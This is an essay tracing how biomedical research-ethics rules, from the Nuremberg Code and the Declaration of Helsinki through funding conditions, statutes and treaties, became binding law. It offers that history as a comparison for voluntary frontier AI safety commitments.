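# How biomedical research ethics moved from voluntary codes to binding law, and whether frontier AI commitments will follow

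## What makes a research-ethics rule binding

Biomedical research ethics is the set of rules for experiments on people. It covers what researchers must tell participants, which risks they may ask participants to take, and who checks the plan before work starts. The modern rules date from August 1947, when American judges at Nuremberg convicted doctors who had run lethal experiments on concentration-camp prisoners and, in the same judgment, set out ten principles for permissible research. Doctors' organisations then wrote their own codes. The best known is the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964.

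For years, most researchers could ignore these texts without penalty. Today, a researcher who ignores the rules can lose a grant or the right to test a drug, have to pay damages and, in France or California, go to jail. How did the rules become binding?

Doctors were never entirely exempt from the law. Frankel (1972), in *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects*, traced malpractice suits back to 1767, when an English court penalised a surgeon for using a new procedure without the patient's consent. In 1935 a Michigan court accepted that medicine needs some experimentation, provided the patient knows and agrees. But malpractice law applied only after an injury, and only if the patient found out and sued. Before 1950 no federal or state statute in the United States specifically regulated research on people.

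The question matters for artificial intelligence because AI companies may be at an early stage of a similar move from voluntary commitments to binding law. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, began by publishing their own safety policies and signing joint pledges with governments. These frontier AI commitments were voluntary, but legislators have since started to write some of them into law. Since January 2026, for instance, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Medicine has already made this move over several decades, and nearly every stage can be dated, so its history can serve as a comparison.

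### The vocabulary

A person gives informed consent when they know a study's purpose and risks, are free to refuse, and agree to take part. Prior ethics review means that a committee independent of the researcher approves a study before it begins. Americans call such a committee an institutional review board.

Either requirement can appear in texts of very different force. A voluntary code, or declaration, is a published set of rules that no public authority can enforce by itself. Soft law covers rules that states or organisations endorse but have no legal duty to follow. The boundary is loose, and Guzman and Meyer (2010) noted in *International Soft Law* that scholars had reached no consensus about soft law although the concept had existed for years. Hard law means statutes, regulations and treaties, which create legal duties. A rule is binding if it rests on a legal duty and somebody can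 penalise those who break it.

A treaty is a written agreement that creates legal duties between states. Signing one usually commits a government to little. A state is bound only once it has ratified the treaty, meaning that it has formally accepted it, and enough states have ratified for the treaty to enter into force. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine opened for signature in April 1997 and needed five ratifications to enter into force, which it did in December 1999. Marín Castán (2021), in *Sobre el significado y alcance de los hitos más decisivos*, classes it as hard law because it binds the states that ratify it. UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics and human rights covers many of the same topics but is soft law.

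Governments also have easier ways to make a code binding. Under a funding condition, a grant recipient must obey the rule or lose the money. Under a market-access condition, a company must obey it to sell its product. Incorporation by reference takes even less effort, because legislators make an existing code compulsory by citing it in a law instead of drafting the rules themselves.

### Three tests of how legal a rule is

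*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) breaks the crude distinction between hard and soft law into three scales. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states or people, so that their conduct comes under legal scrutiny. Precision is the degree to which the rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is the degree to which third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes over it and perhaps add to it. The paper is about relations between states, but its model of hard law is the domestic statute, and the scales apply easily enough to rules for hospitals.

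The strongest obligation is an unconditional duty in language that shows an intent to be bound. Weaker forms are, in descending order, duties with escape clauses, exhortation, recommendations and norms from bodies with no power to make law, and texts whose drafters expressly deny any legal intent. Precision ranges from rules that leave only narrow questions of interpretation to wording so vague that nobody can tell whether a party has complied. Delegation is ranked separately for disputes and rule-making. For disputes, it ranges from courts whose rulings bind, through arbitration and mediation, to political bargaining. For rule-making, it ranges from binding regulations with central enforcement to a forum for talks.

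A rule can score high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere binds its parties and is quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority to a third party. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, is vaguely worded but backed by strong courts. Abbott and colleagues treat that combination as virtually equal to the hardest law because judges and agencies supply the missing detail over time. They weight obligation most heavily, then delegation, then precision.

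The scales deliberately leave out compliance, because a definition that included obedience would make it impossible to ask whether law increases obedience. They also leave out how demanding a rule is, since a declaration and a statute can have identical content. They do not require a sovereign who punishes, because hardly any international rule would meet that requirement. That allowance makes sense for states but is less necessary for a doctor or a company inside one country, so the definition of "binding" above still requires someone who can impose a penalty.

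### One rule, consent, in four forms

The Nuremberg judges wrote the first form of the rule. They gave their verdict on 19 August 1947, according to *Nuremberg Code Establishes the Principle of Informed Consent*, and in the preamble to *The Nuremberg Code* (1947) they presented its principles as necessary "to satisfy moral, ethical and legal concepts". The Code is very precise. It declares voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and requires that the person have legal capacity and decide free of force, fraud, deceit or duress. The researcher must first explain the experiment's nature, duration, purpose and method, its hazards, and its possible effects on health. Everyone who initiates, directs or engages in the experiment is personally responsible, and nobody may pass on that responsibility "with impunity".

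*The Nuremberg Code* names no court, agency or penalty, which leaves unclear who would punish a violation. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that judges wrote the Code for the courtroom, whereas physicians wrote the Declaration of Helsinki for physicians, and that no international trial over human experiments has taken place since Nuremberg. The Code arguably had legal force as part of a criminal judgment under which men were hanged, but the tribunal's authority reached only the defendants before it. The Code was precise, but it was doubtful at best that it bound a researcher in Boston or Lyon in 1950, and no outside body had been given authority to enforce it.

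Nineteen years later the United States government made a much vaguer rule a condition of its funding, and that rule had more force. William Stewart, the Surgeon General, announced on 8 February 1966 that the Public Health Service would award no grant for clinical research on people unless the applicant had described how a committee of the investigator's colleagues would review the work beforehand. The Public Health Service's *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation* (1966) made the committee responsible for judging the rights and welfare of the participants, the methods for securing informed consent, and the risks and potential medical benefits. A revision of 1 July extended the policy to all the Service's research, training and demonstration awards and required institutions to keep documentary evidence of consent. It also introduced the "assurance", a standing written promise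 covering a whole institution. After 1 November the Service would not consider an application from an institution without one.

Stewart never defined adequate consent, and a clarification that December allowed that many surveys and observational studies might not need fully informed consent. The policy also bound only researchers who took Public Health Service money. It had force because it delegated the judgment of each project to a committee, and an agency could withhold the funds. Frankel reported that the National Institutes of Health, the Service's research arm, supplied about 53% of federal support for medical research in fiscal 1970. It awarded more than 11,000 research grants that year, and slightly over 30% of them, or at least 3,300, involved human subjects.

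Abbott and colleagues describe the same mechanism at the World Bank, whose policies on environmental assessment and Indigenous peoples become legally binding once the Bank writes them into a loan agreement. In the United States, the mechanism grew into the Common Rule. At the time of Williams's *Federal Protection for Human Research Subjects*, the rule covered research funded by any of 19 federal agencies and required committee review, informed consent and institutional assurances.

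Congress had meanwhile put consent into a statute. Section 103(b) of the *Drug Amendments of 1962* required a company that wanted to test an unapproved drug on people to have its investigators certify that they would tell patients the drug was experimental and obtain their consent, "except where they deem it not feasible" or, in their professional judgment, against the patients' interests. This rule has high obligation. It also has high delegation, because a government department writes the regulations and grants or refuses permission. Its precision is poor, because the doctor bound by the duty also decides when it applies. Time's 1962 report *New Drug Law* praised the exception as a sensible compromise and quoted an industry spokesman as saying, "The drug industry can live with that."

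Regulators later took much of that discretion away from the doctor. Under current US federal drug regulations, a review board must find and document that five conditions are met before waiving consent for a low-risk study, including that the study involves no more than minimal risk.

A rule could score well and still not be followed. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in 1976 that in most cases clinical investigators were not fully complying with the drug-testing rules. Since the 1962 law, the Food and Drug Administration had referred four cases to the Department of Justice, which prosecuted two investigators, both for submitting fraudulent data.

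Other statutes regulate researchers directly. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code* (2025), California forbids any medical experiment on a person without that person's informed consent, subject to special provisions for people who cannot consent. The penalties, also on FindLaw, start with damages of $500 to $10,000 for negligently failing to obtain consent. A wilful failure that exposes someone to a known, substantial risk of serious injury is a crime, punishable by up to a year in jail, a $50,000 fine, or both. Most of the chapter does not apply to investigators who follow the federal consent rules at institutions with a federal assurance, but according to Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 24178*, the penalties section still does, so these investigators can face state criminal penalties as well as the loss of federal funding.

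France goes further and backs both consent and prior ethics review with criminal penalties. Its criminal code, as translated by French Business Law, sets three years' imprisonment and a €45,000 fine for interventional research without consent. French Business Law's *Article L1128-5* gives one year's imprisonment and a €15,000 fine for research without a favourable committee opinion.

A treaty moves the duty from the doctor to the state. Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids medical or scientific experimentation on anyone without free consent, in a single sentence that doesn't list what the researcher must explain. Abbott and colleagues use the Covenant as an example of law hardening over time, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was explicitly aspirational, while the Covenant created binding obligations and modest institutions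 to implement them.

The Oviedo Convention is fuller, and it requires consent to research to be express, specific and documented. Marín Castán divides its provisions into individual rights that courts can apply directly and instructions to governments to pass the necessary domestic law. The European Court of Human Rights can give advisory opinions on what the Convention means, but individuals can complain to it about a breach only if the same right also appears in the European Convention on Human Rights. Obligation is therefore high, precision moderate and international delegation weak. The treaty applies to researchers through the laws of the states that have ratified it, and those states impose any fines or prison terms.

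### The main instruments, 1900–2026

In *The Declaration of Helsinki*, a lecture for the declaration's fiftieth anniversary, Sprumont (2014) described the trend of those fifty years as "from self-regulation to legislation". Some dates differ by a year depending on which event is counted. Sprumont dates the Belmont Report to 1978 and the European research protocol to 2004, while the table uses 1979, when the report was officially published, and 2005, when the protocol opened for signature. A lag is the time between two dated events, such as a scandal's exposure and the statute that followed.

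| Year | Instrument | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Prussian directive on non-therapeutic interventions | Ministry instruction to clinics |
| 1931 | German guidelines on new treatments and human experiments | Ministry guidelines |
| 1947 | Nuremberg Code | Voluntary code inside a criminal judgment |
| 1953 | NIH Clinical Center rules (US) | Agency policy for its own hospital |
| 1962 | Drug Amendments (US) | Statute; market-access condition |
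| 1964 | Declaration of Helsinki | Voluntary code |
| 1966 | Public Health Service review policy (US) | Funding condition |
| 1966 | International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 7 | Treaty, in force 1976 |
| 1974 | National Research Act (US) | Statute |
| 1978 | Human-subjects act (California) | Statute with criminal penalties |
| 1979 | Belmont Report (US) | Official statement of principles |
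| 1981 | Revised consent and review-board rules (US) | Regulations |
| 1982 | Guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences | Voluntary code |
| 1988 | Huriet–Sérusclat Act (France) | Statute |
| 1991 | Common Rule (US) | Regulation; funding condition |
| 1996 | Good Clinical Practice guideline (US, EU, Japan) | Soft law |
| 1997 | Oviedo Convention | Treaty, in force 1999 |
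| 2001 | EU Clinical Trials Directive | Hard law, through national statutes |
| 2005 | Oviedo protocol on biomedical research | Treaty, in force 2007 |
| 2005 | UNESCO declaration on bioethics and human rights | Soft law |
| 2014 | EU Clinical Trials Regulation | Hard law, applicable from 2022 |
| 2024 | Declaration of Helsinki, latest revision | Voluntary code |
| 2025 | Good Clinical Practice guideline, third revision | Soft law |

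## How doctors wrote the codes and resisted the law

The ten points of the Nuremberg Code began as a response to a defence argument. When the doctors' trial opened on 9 December 1946, 20 of the 23 defendants were physicians. The defence lawyers argued that the Allies had experimented on prisoners too. Lederer, in *The Cold War and Beyond*, describes how Robert Servatius, counsel for Hitler's doctor Karl Brandt, produced a 1945 issue of *Life* with photographs of American convicts in a government malaria study. He asked Werner Leibbrand, a German psychiatrist and medical historian testifying for the prosecution, whether such men could really volunteer. Leibbrand said they could not, so the prosecution's own ethics witness had now condemned American research. According to Shuster (1997), in *Fifty Years Later*, the prosecutors therefore had to define when a risky experiment on a person was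 permissible at all.

They already had a draft by Andrew Ivy, a leading physiologist whom the American Medical Association had chosen to advise them. He had written a set of rules in September 1946 and given each of them a copy. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed in 1994 to investigate Cold War research, later compared these rules with the Code. According to ACHRE's *The American Expert, the American Medical Association, and the Nuremburg Medical Trial*, the judges took five of the ten points almost verbatim from Ivy, along with parts of the first, on consent.

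Leo Alexander, an American army psychiatrist who also advised the prosecutors, has a rival claim to authorship. Miller (2022) reports in *The True History of the Nuremberg Code* that Alexander's papers at Duke University include a document with six principles that reappear nearly word for word in the Code. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes the ten points as a revision of Alexander's six. Both men's claims can be true, because ACHRE found that Alexander's memorandum of April 1947 repeated much of Ivy's text. Shuster credits the judges with strengthening the consent requirement and adding the subject's right to end the experiment.

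Most of the other points concern the researcher's conduct. The experiment must be expected to produce results that are useful to society and unobtainable by other methods, and it must build on animal studies. Researchers must avoid unnecessary suffering, keep the risk in proportion to the importance of the problem, and stop if injury or death looks likely. They may not start an experiment that they expect to kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps," where they are also subjects.

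The judges presented all this as something researchers already accepted. Ivy had supported that view, testifying that the American rules were identical to those of the profession across the civilised world. Under cross-examination he conceded that no such rules had existed in print in America before December 1946, and that the Association had adopted its rules because of his work for the trial. Lederer notes that the Association's leaders had considered a consent rule thirty years earlier and rejected it, partly because they thought it would impede research. The Association adopted its three short requirements two days after the trial opened. Its journal printed them in small type in the minutes of a long meeting, where ACHRE thought only an exceptionally diligent reader would have found them.

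Germany already had better rules on paper. Its interior ministry's 1931 guidelines required consent for research on patients as well as on healthy people, and ACHRE's *Nuremburg and Research with Patients* describes them as considerably more comprehensive than the Code. Ivy mentioned them twice in his testimony, but the prosecutor dropped the subject both times. No defendant was accused of exploiting patients who believed they were receiving treatment, so nobody at the trial had to work out the hardest case, which is what consent means when the researcher is also the patient's doctor. Much of the argument over the next thirty years was about that question.

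### "A good code for barbarians"

American doctors mostly took the Code as a judgment on Nazis. Moreno (1997), in *Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical Ethics*, gives four reasons. The crimes seemed too extreme to be relevant to researchers who followed their consciences, and the camps were unlike normal research settings. Doctors also believed that the Hippocratic tradition was enough for the profession to police itself. Finally, an absolute rule of voluntary consent would have ended research on children, which was already common.

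Jay Katz, a psychiatrist who taught law at Yale, summed up the prevailing view of the Nuremberg Code as "a good code for barbarians but an unnecessary code for ordinary physicians". He disagreed, and in *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* (1996) he argued from the text of the judgment that the judges never meant to confine their principles to Nazi crimes or to exempt ordinary hospital research.

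When ACHRE interviewed medical researchers in 1995 about the late 1940s, few had vivid memories of the trial. An exception was Herbert Abrams, a radiologist who had trained at Montefiore Hospital in the Bronx, which had taken in Jewish doctors who fled Germany. Popular magazines of the period ran admiring stories about human guinea pigs. Lederer quotes a 1952 *New York Times* report on an 18-year-old student who died in a blood-preservation experiment at the University of Washington. The physicians said they would gladly take part in the same experiment the next day, and the student's father hoped the death would not deter the work.

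The neglect extended beyond the United States. In a BMJ editorial, *The Declaration of Helsinki*, Goodyear, Krleza-Jeric and Lemmens (2007) attributed the Code's small effect on practice to its association with Nazi war crimes. British hospitals began to set up a general system for reviewing research only after 1967, prompted by an American grant rule.

### The Pentagon adopts the Code in secret

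The American officials who took the Code most seriously were preparing for nuclear war. Around 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department wanted to know how much radiation the crew of a nuclear-powered aircraft could safely absorb, and some of their advisers proposed exposing prisoner volunteers to find out. Shields Warren, who ran the Commission's biology and medicine division, objected that the country had only recently finished "trying Germans for doing exactly the same thing". Moreno, who worked on ACHRE's staff and used its declassified records, found that the Army opposed the idea, the Navy favoured it, and the argument continued in private for two more years.

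In October 1952 a Pentagon lawyer named Stephen Jackson advised that the department had to use the Nuremberg principles in their entirety because they "already had international juridical sanction". He treated the Code as law that bound the United States government, which hardly any American doctor did at the time. He added a ban on experiments on prisoners of war, and Anna Rosenberg, an assistant secretary of defense, added a requirement of written consent. Internal opposition was considerable, and officials failed to win over the heads of the three services before the change of administration. They left the decision to Eisenhower's new Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, who approved the policy on 26 February 1953.

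Wilson's memorandum to the services, the Department of Defense's *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research* (1953), both permitted and restricted research on human subjects. It opened by calling human subjects "the only feasible means" of developing realistic defences against atomic, biological and chemical weapons, and its rules applied only to research in those three fields.

Very little changed as a result. The government kept the memorandum top secret until 1975, so research subjects could hardly invoke it. According to *Military Personnel as Research Subjects*, military and civilian researchers kept experimenting with little regard for either the Code or the 1953 policy. The Army issued its own version in June 1953 and required the Secretary of the Army to approve projects, but never described in detail which experiments needed approval. The National Academies' *Veterans at Risk*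 (1993), a study of wartime and Cold War gas testing, cites a report that called this gap a "loophole" allowing "selective compliance".

The Department of Defense's own *Report on Search for Human Radiation Experiment Records* (1997) is kinder to the policy, crediting the memorandum with setting the standard for each service until 1974. That is true on paper, but the policy failed in practice. Moreno attributes the failure to lawyers and administrators without medical training, who had tried to impose conditions that researchers considered irrelevant or unrealistic. The memorandum came from the top of a military hierarchy and drew on the precise terms of the Code, but that was not enough without someone outside the research team checking compliance.

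### The Declaration of Helsinki

From 1954 to 1964 the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, worked on its own code. Its drafters addressed the case the Nuremberg judges had never faced.

They responded by relaxing the consent requirement. The 1964 declaration still required subjects to be fully informed and agree freely when the research offered them no benefit. When doctors combined research with treatment, they had to obtain consent only "if at all possible, consistent with patient psychology". A doctor who judged that the truth would upset a patient could therefore withhold it, much as the American drug law of 1962 had allowed. The declaration also let guardians consent for people who lacked legal capacity, whereas the Code had required subjects to have it.

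The drafters dropped some prohibitions too. Sprumont notes that a 1962 draft banned research on prisoners and on children in institutions and that the adopted declaration did not. In his lecture slides he blames American and pharmaceutical-industry influence but offers no evidence for it. His explanation is plausible, since American researchers relied heavily on prisoners, as the malaria studies had shown. American research lobbyists did want a looser standard. Scientists had founded the National Society for Medical Research, with Ivy as secretary-treasurer, to fend off opponents of animal experiments. In 1959 it held a conference in Chicago. A committee it had set up to re-evaluate the Nuremberg principles recommended that consent be "either explicit or reasonably presumed" and that third parties be able to give permission.

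Some critics went further and accused the World Medical Association of deliberately undermining the Code to distance doctors from Nazi medicine. Shuster reports that this accusation gained credibility in 1992, when the Association elected as its president Hans-Joachim Sewering, a former member of the SS, who withdrew after public criticism. Whatever the motive, some of the changes were worse than others. A rule that only a legally competent adult can consent would have ended paediatric research, so some provision for guardians was probably unavoidable. The exception for patient psychology is much harder to defend, because it left the decision to the doctor, who had the most to gain from the patient's ignorance.

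The Association revised the declaration in Tokyo in 1975 and made it considerably tougher. Researchers now had to write a protocol and send it to a specially appointed independent committee for "consideration, comment and guidance". Journals were not to accept reports of experiments that broke the declaration's principles. Editors could apply the journal rule without help from any government, and it is the closest the declaration has come to having its own penalty. The doctors were following the state in requiring committees, since the US Public Health Service had made committee review a condition of its grants nine years earlier.

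Goodyear and colleagues describe the declaration's first quarter-century as a time of minor changes. The 1975 revision was more substantial than that suggests, but there was little public controversy until a dispute over placebos in the 1990s. Researchers in developing countries were testing ways to stop mothers passing HIV to their babies, and they gave some of the women a placebo although an effective treatment already existed. Critics said that this set a lower ethical standard for poor countries than for rich ones. The Association added a reference to placebos in 1996 and approved a major revision in 2000 without consensus. The new text said that researchers should test a new treatment against the best current one and allowed a placebo only where no proven treatment existed. Two years later, a footnote also allowed placebos in trials with compelling scientific reasons to use them and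 in trials for minor conditions. The Association added another footnote in 2004, but the dispute continued.

The US Food and Drug Administration's regulations had cited the Declaration of Helsinki as a standard for foreign drug trials, but in 2008 the agency dropped the reference and required "good clinical practice" instead. A code that gets its legal force from a citation is vulnerable because the agency can delete the citation without consulting the people who wrote the code.

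The latest revision, from 2024, is less combative. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Declaration of Helsinki turns 60*, the Oxford neonatologist and ethicist Dominic Wilkinson notes that it now calls research subjects "participants", mentions environmental sustainability, and addresses stored data and tissue. Earlier versions emphasised keeping vulnerable people out of research. The new one puts more weight on including them, because excluding children or pregnant women leaves doctors with little evidence on how to treat them. Wilkinson still faults the declaration for a one-size-fits-all approach. A trial comparing two antiseptics that surgeons already use adds no risk for the patient, yet the declaration seems to demand a full review and explicit consent. Outside a trial, surgeons can choose either antiseptic without asking anyone.

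Sixty years of drafting by doctors gave lawmakers text to work from. Shuster notes that the Code and the declaration both served as models for the US federal research regulations, and British law and policy cite the declaration today. Goodyear and colleagues call the declaration "more symbolic than instrumental", with only limited direct legal authority, which seems a little harsh. Officials who wanted a rule did not have to invent one or persuade doctors that its content was reasonable, because doctors had already endorsed it. But officials could choose which parts to adopt. Shuster found that no nation had adopted the whole Nuremberg Code as law, and no major medical association had adopted all of it as ethics.

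### Henry Beecher and the responsible investigator

Henry Beecher, professor of anaesthesia at Harvard, did more than any other American doctor to expose abuses in medical research, but he did not want the government to regulate the field. According to Harvard Magazine, the chief US army surgeon in Europe had warned him that medical research for mind control would violate the Nuremberg Code, and in 1952 he wrote to a Navy colleague that he was "much concerned" about the moral problems of human experiments. In a 1958 memorandum to a Harvard committee, he described the questions as "much too complex" for rigid rules in most cases.

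In 1961 Harvard Medical School noticed a new clause in its Army research contracts that essentially repeated the Nuremberg Code. Joseph Gardella, an assistant dean, objected that the Code was written with Nazi atrocities in mind and was not necessarily suited to research in the United States. He also doubted that sick people could understand complicated information. Beecher agreed to draft a statement of Harvard's own principles, which relied less on consent and more on the relationship between patient and doctor. After negotiations, the Army let Harvard substitute these principles for the Nuremberg wording.

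In June 1966 Beecher's *Ethics and Clinical Research*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, described 22 studies in which researchers had endangered people, usually without any sign that those people knew of the danger. In one, doctors withheld penicillin from servicemen with streptococcal infections although they knew it prevented rheumatic fever. In another, researchers injected live cancer cells into elderly hospital patients. Beecher left out the researchers' names, but the work came from leading institutions and had appeared in respected journals. Katz, Brown and colleagues, who later investigated the Tuskegee syphilis study for the US government, quoted his charge that researchers had not explained the risks to their patients.

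Beecher considered consent an important goal, but he relied on good doctors rather than consent to protect research subjects. ACHRE records that in 1965 he criticised the Code for its "naive assumption" that consent is easy to obtain. In 1966 he wrote that the presence of "a truly responsible investigator" was a far more dependable protection. He also argued that journals should refuse to publish improperly obtained data, an idea the World Medical Association adopted in 1975.

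He had a point about consent. In the 1990s ACHRE interviewed hundreds of patients across the United States and found that trust in doctors and hospitals was widespread, but understanding of research varied. Someone who trusts the doctor completely and only half understands the study may sign nearly anything, so a signature alone cannot protect them.

But Beecher's own evidence counts against relying on responsible investigators. The people behind the 22 studies were respected investigators at good institutions, and reviewers and editors had approved their work for publication. If the profession could not recognise irresponsible investigators from their papers, patients could not be expected to recognise them on the ward. Beecher offered no way to tell responsible investigators from the others in advance, as a committee is meant to do.

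The two sides disagreed mostly about who should regulate, and much less about what the rules should say. The American Medical Association, the Nuremberg judges and the World Medical Association all required consent from healthy volunteers and wanted qualified researchers and some weighing of risk against benefit. Beecher could have accepted most of these requirements. The content of the rules was in serious dispute only for research on patients. Otherwise the two sides argued over whether colleagues or the state would judge a researcher who broke the rules, and whether the penalty would go beyond disapproval.

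The Public Health Service's 1966 policy gave each side part of what it wanted, because the government required the review and the researcher's colleagues carried it out. Beecher's article cannot have caused the policy, which came four months earlier.

### Britain's college of physicians, 1967 to 1991

For more than two decades, British doctors ran the kind of system that Beecher preferred. Hedgecoe (2016), in *Scandals, Ethics and regulatory change in biomedical research*, reconstructed its history from government and professional archives and interviews with officials. The system began when medical researchers at University College London, reacting to the US Surgeon General's grant rule, asked Max Rosenheim, president of the Royal College of Physicians, to convene a committee. In July 1967 the College recommended that every hospital authority make sure a group of doctors approved all research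 projects.

The health ministry sent hospitals a circular in 1968 asking them to respond positively, and took no further action. By 1971 a survey had counted 238 research ethics committees, covering every teaching hospital and 70% of the others. That was fast, since a bill drafted in 1967 might well not have become law by then, let alone led to working committees.

Nobody had specified who should sit on the committees, which studies they had to review or what a review involved. The College gave more detail in 1973, and the department backed it with another circular in 1975, again without accepting responsibility for running the committees. From 1974 the committees' chairs met regularly to compare practice on matters such as membership and how often to meet, and the College published guidelines in 1984 and 1990. The committees recruited some lay members, at first against the department's express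 wishes.

The clearest test came in 1977, when the Patients' Association, a consumer group that owed its existence to the whistleblowing physician Maurice Pappworth, drafted a Medical Experimentation Act. It would have required "express voluntary consent in writing" for any medical research, with penalties of up to three months in prison or a £500 fine. The department called the bill "too restrictive" and said it preferred the system it had worked out "in consultation with the medical profession". Parliament never debated it. Ministers might have rejected the bill anyway, but the College's committees gave them a respectable reason to, and no other proposal at the time would have put a legal duty on researchers.

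The College lost control of the committees in 1991 for reasons that had little to do with research subjects. Throughout the 1980s, researchers running studies at several hospitals complained that committees varied too much in membership, expertise and scope. The British Medical Association wanted a central committee to standardise them. The Medical Research Council was also sceptical of centralisation, and the College defeated the proposal, but the complaints continued and strengthened the case for common rules.

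Margaret Thatcher's government was trying to limit doctors' power, for instance by putting professional managers into hospitals. A former official told Hedgecoe that Edwina Currie, a junior health minister, was furious to learn that a consultant had let trainee doctors examine anaesthetised women without their consent. The health department drafted guidelines on consent to treatment. At one meeting a distinguished doctor protested that if patients knew what doctors wanted to do, "they bloody won't let us do it!" Officials then applied the same thinking to research. The former official recalled that the existing ethics committees were seen as mainly protecting the profession from disrepute.

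In 1991 the department issued its own guidelines, known as the Red Book, and made district health authorities responsible for setting up the committees. Hedgecoe concludes that research misconduct did not cause the change. The Red Book was still guidance, without the kind of criminal penalties the Patients' Association had wanted fourteen years earlier, but the power to write the rules had moved from a medical college to a government department. The College kept updating its own guidelines. The department's 2001 rules for ethics committees mentioned the advice of "august bodies such as Royal Colleges", but the 2011 version did not mention the College.

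## When scandals produced law and when they did not

Most short histories of research ethics go from one scandal to the next. *Effects on Research*, a page by the CDC, the American agency that ran the Tuskegee syphilis study in its last years, is typical. It says that after the study "the government changed its research practices", and lists the statute of 1974 as the first change. British ethics committees don't fit that pattern, because control of them passed from doctors to the health department in 1991 without a research scandal. It matters which pattern is more common, because no one can predict when a scandal will happen, but anyone can observe rules building up gradually.

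### Two accounts of how the rules change

The first account borrows the term punctuated equilibrium from evolutionary biology. An institution stays much the same for long periods because its underlying structure allows only small adjustments, until a shock breaks that structure and a new one quickly replaces it. In research ethics the shock is a scandal. Hedgecoe found this to be the dominant explanation in the scholarly literature, under names including "moral panics" and "disaster response". Its supporters often complain that frightened policymakers overreact and tie up harmless research.

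The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen offer a rival account, in which change begins inside institutions. Officials and professionals add new rules to old ones, a process Mahoney and Thelen call layering. Each addition is minor, but after twenty years the additions may amount to a different system. Sometimes a new body competes with an old one and gradually takes over its work, which they call displacement. On this view, a scandal often occurs when change is already under way, and it gets the credit because the public saw the scandal but not the earlier changes.

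Hedgecoe drew two predictions from the first account, that changes in ethics review should mostly follow scandals and that scandals should lead directly to changes. Layering implies that much of a new rule should exist in some weaker form before the scandal breaks, that some large changes should come with no scandal near them, and that some scandals should change very little. A list of dates cannot show which account is right, since both allow for a scandal in one year and a law two years later. The better evidence is what officials had already drafted when the story broke.

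### Thalidomide

By the late 1950s, companies were selling the sedative thalidomide in 46 countries, and doctors in many of them recommended it for morning sickness. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the manufacturer that he suspected it of deforming babies in the womb. More than 10,000 children worldwide had birth defects attributed to the drug.

Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better safety data. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that, while its application to sell the drug was pending, the company gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients in what counted as clinical trials. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported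 deformed infants. No law required the doctors to record who had received the drug or to check on them afterwards. The FDA had not known about the distribution, according to its *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. The scandal that reached American newspapers in the summer of 1962 was therefore as much about research as about drug sales.

A bill was already before Congress. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, chiefly because he thought patients paid too much. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which included the FDA, was also planning new legislation. Theodore Ellenbogen, the lawyer who drafted most of its food and drug bills, said in an interview (National Library of Medicine, *Theodore Ellenbogen*, 1974) that the department had been considering new drug controls "long before Kefauver had proposed legislation",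 and that he had written an omnibus bill that also covered food, cosmetics and medical devices. He credited Kefauver with a few ideas, such as making companies print a drug's generic name in reasonably large type beside the brand name.

According to Ellenbogen, officials had discussed the law's central requirement, proof that a drug works, in front of Kefauver's committee while Eisenhower was still president, before Lenz connected the birth defects to thalidomide. Ellenbogen had an interest in showing that his department was not following a senator's lead, and he rewrote much of the transcript himself.

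Kefauver later said that his bill had been losing momentum. To revive it, he alerted the press to thalidomide in July 1962. Both houses passed the bill unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later. Richard McFadyen, the historian who interviewed Ellenbogen, wrote that without the tragedy there would probably have been no legislation.

He is probably right, which supports the first account, but the content of the law supports it less well. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so the law's requirement that companies prove effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. Other provisions addressed the harm more directly. A company now had to send the FDA a detailed outline of a study before testing a drug on people, and investigators had to sign for their supplies and record who received them. The consent clause was added late to a bill that had begun as an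 attack on drug prices. The shock was also not entirely external, because a senator with a stalled bill helped decide when Americans would hear about it.

A generation earlier, a long-delayed bill had also been pending when a drug disaster occurred. Ellenbogen recalled that the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 had taken three Congresses to pass and that its section on new drugs "came in almost accidentally". Congress added that section after Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, killed about a hundred people in 1937.

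### Tuskegee

From the early 1930s the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Macon County, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. According to the National Academies' *The Regulatory Framework for Protecting Humans in Research*, the study never had a formal protocol, and the men believed they were receiving treatment. For taking part, they got free meals, transport, some unrelated health care and, later, a $50 burial stipend. The researchers continued the study after penicillin had become the standard cure.

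The researchers had published their results in journals, so none of this was secret within medicine. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Service, objected internally, and a panel of experts reviewed the study. EBSCO's *Newspaper Breaks Story of Abuses in Tuskegee Syphilis Study* records that only one panel member argued for treating the surviving men. The majority thought treatment would not help the men and the study should continue. Buxtun then leaked documents to a journalist in San Francisco, who passed the story to Jean Heller of the Associated Press. The officials Heller interviewed answered her frankly, apparently without expecting much of a reaction. Her report appeared on 25 July 1972. The study ended nearly four months later, according to Associated Press' *50th anniversary* (2022).

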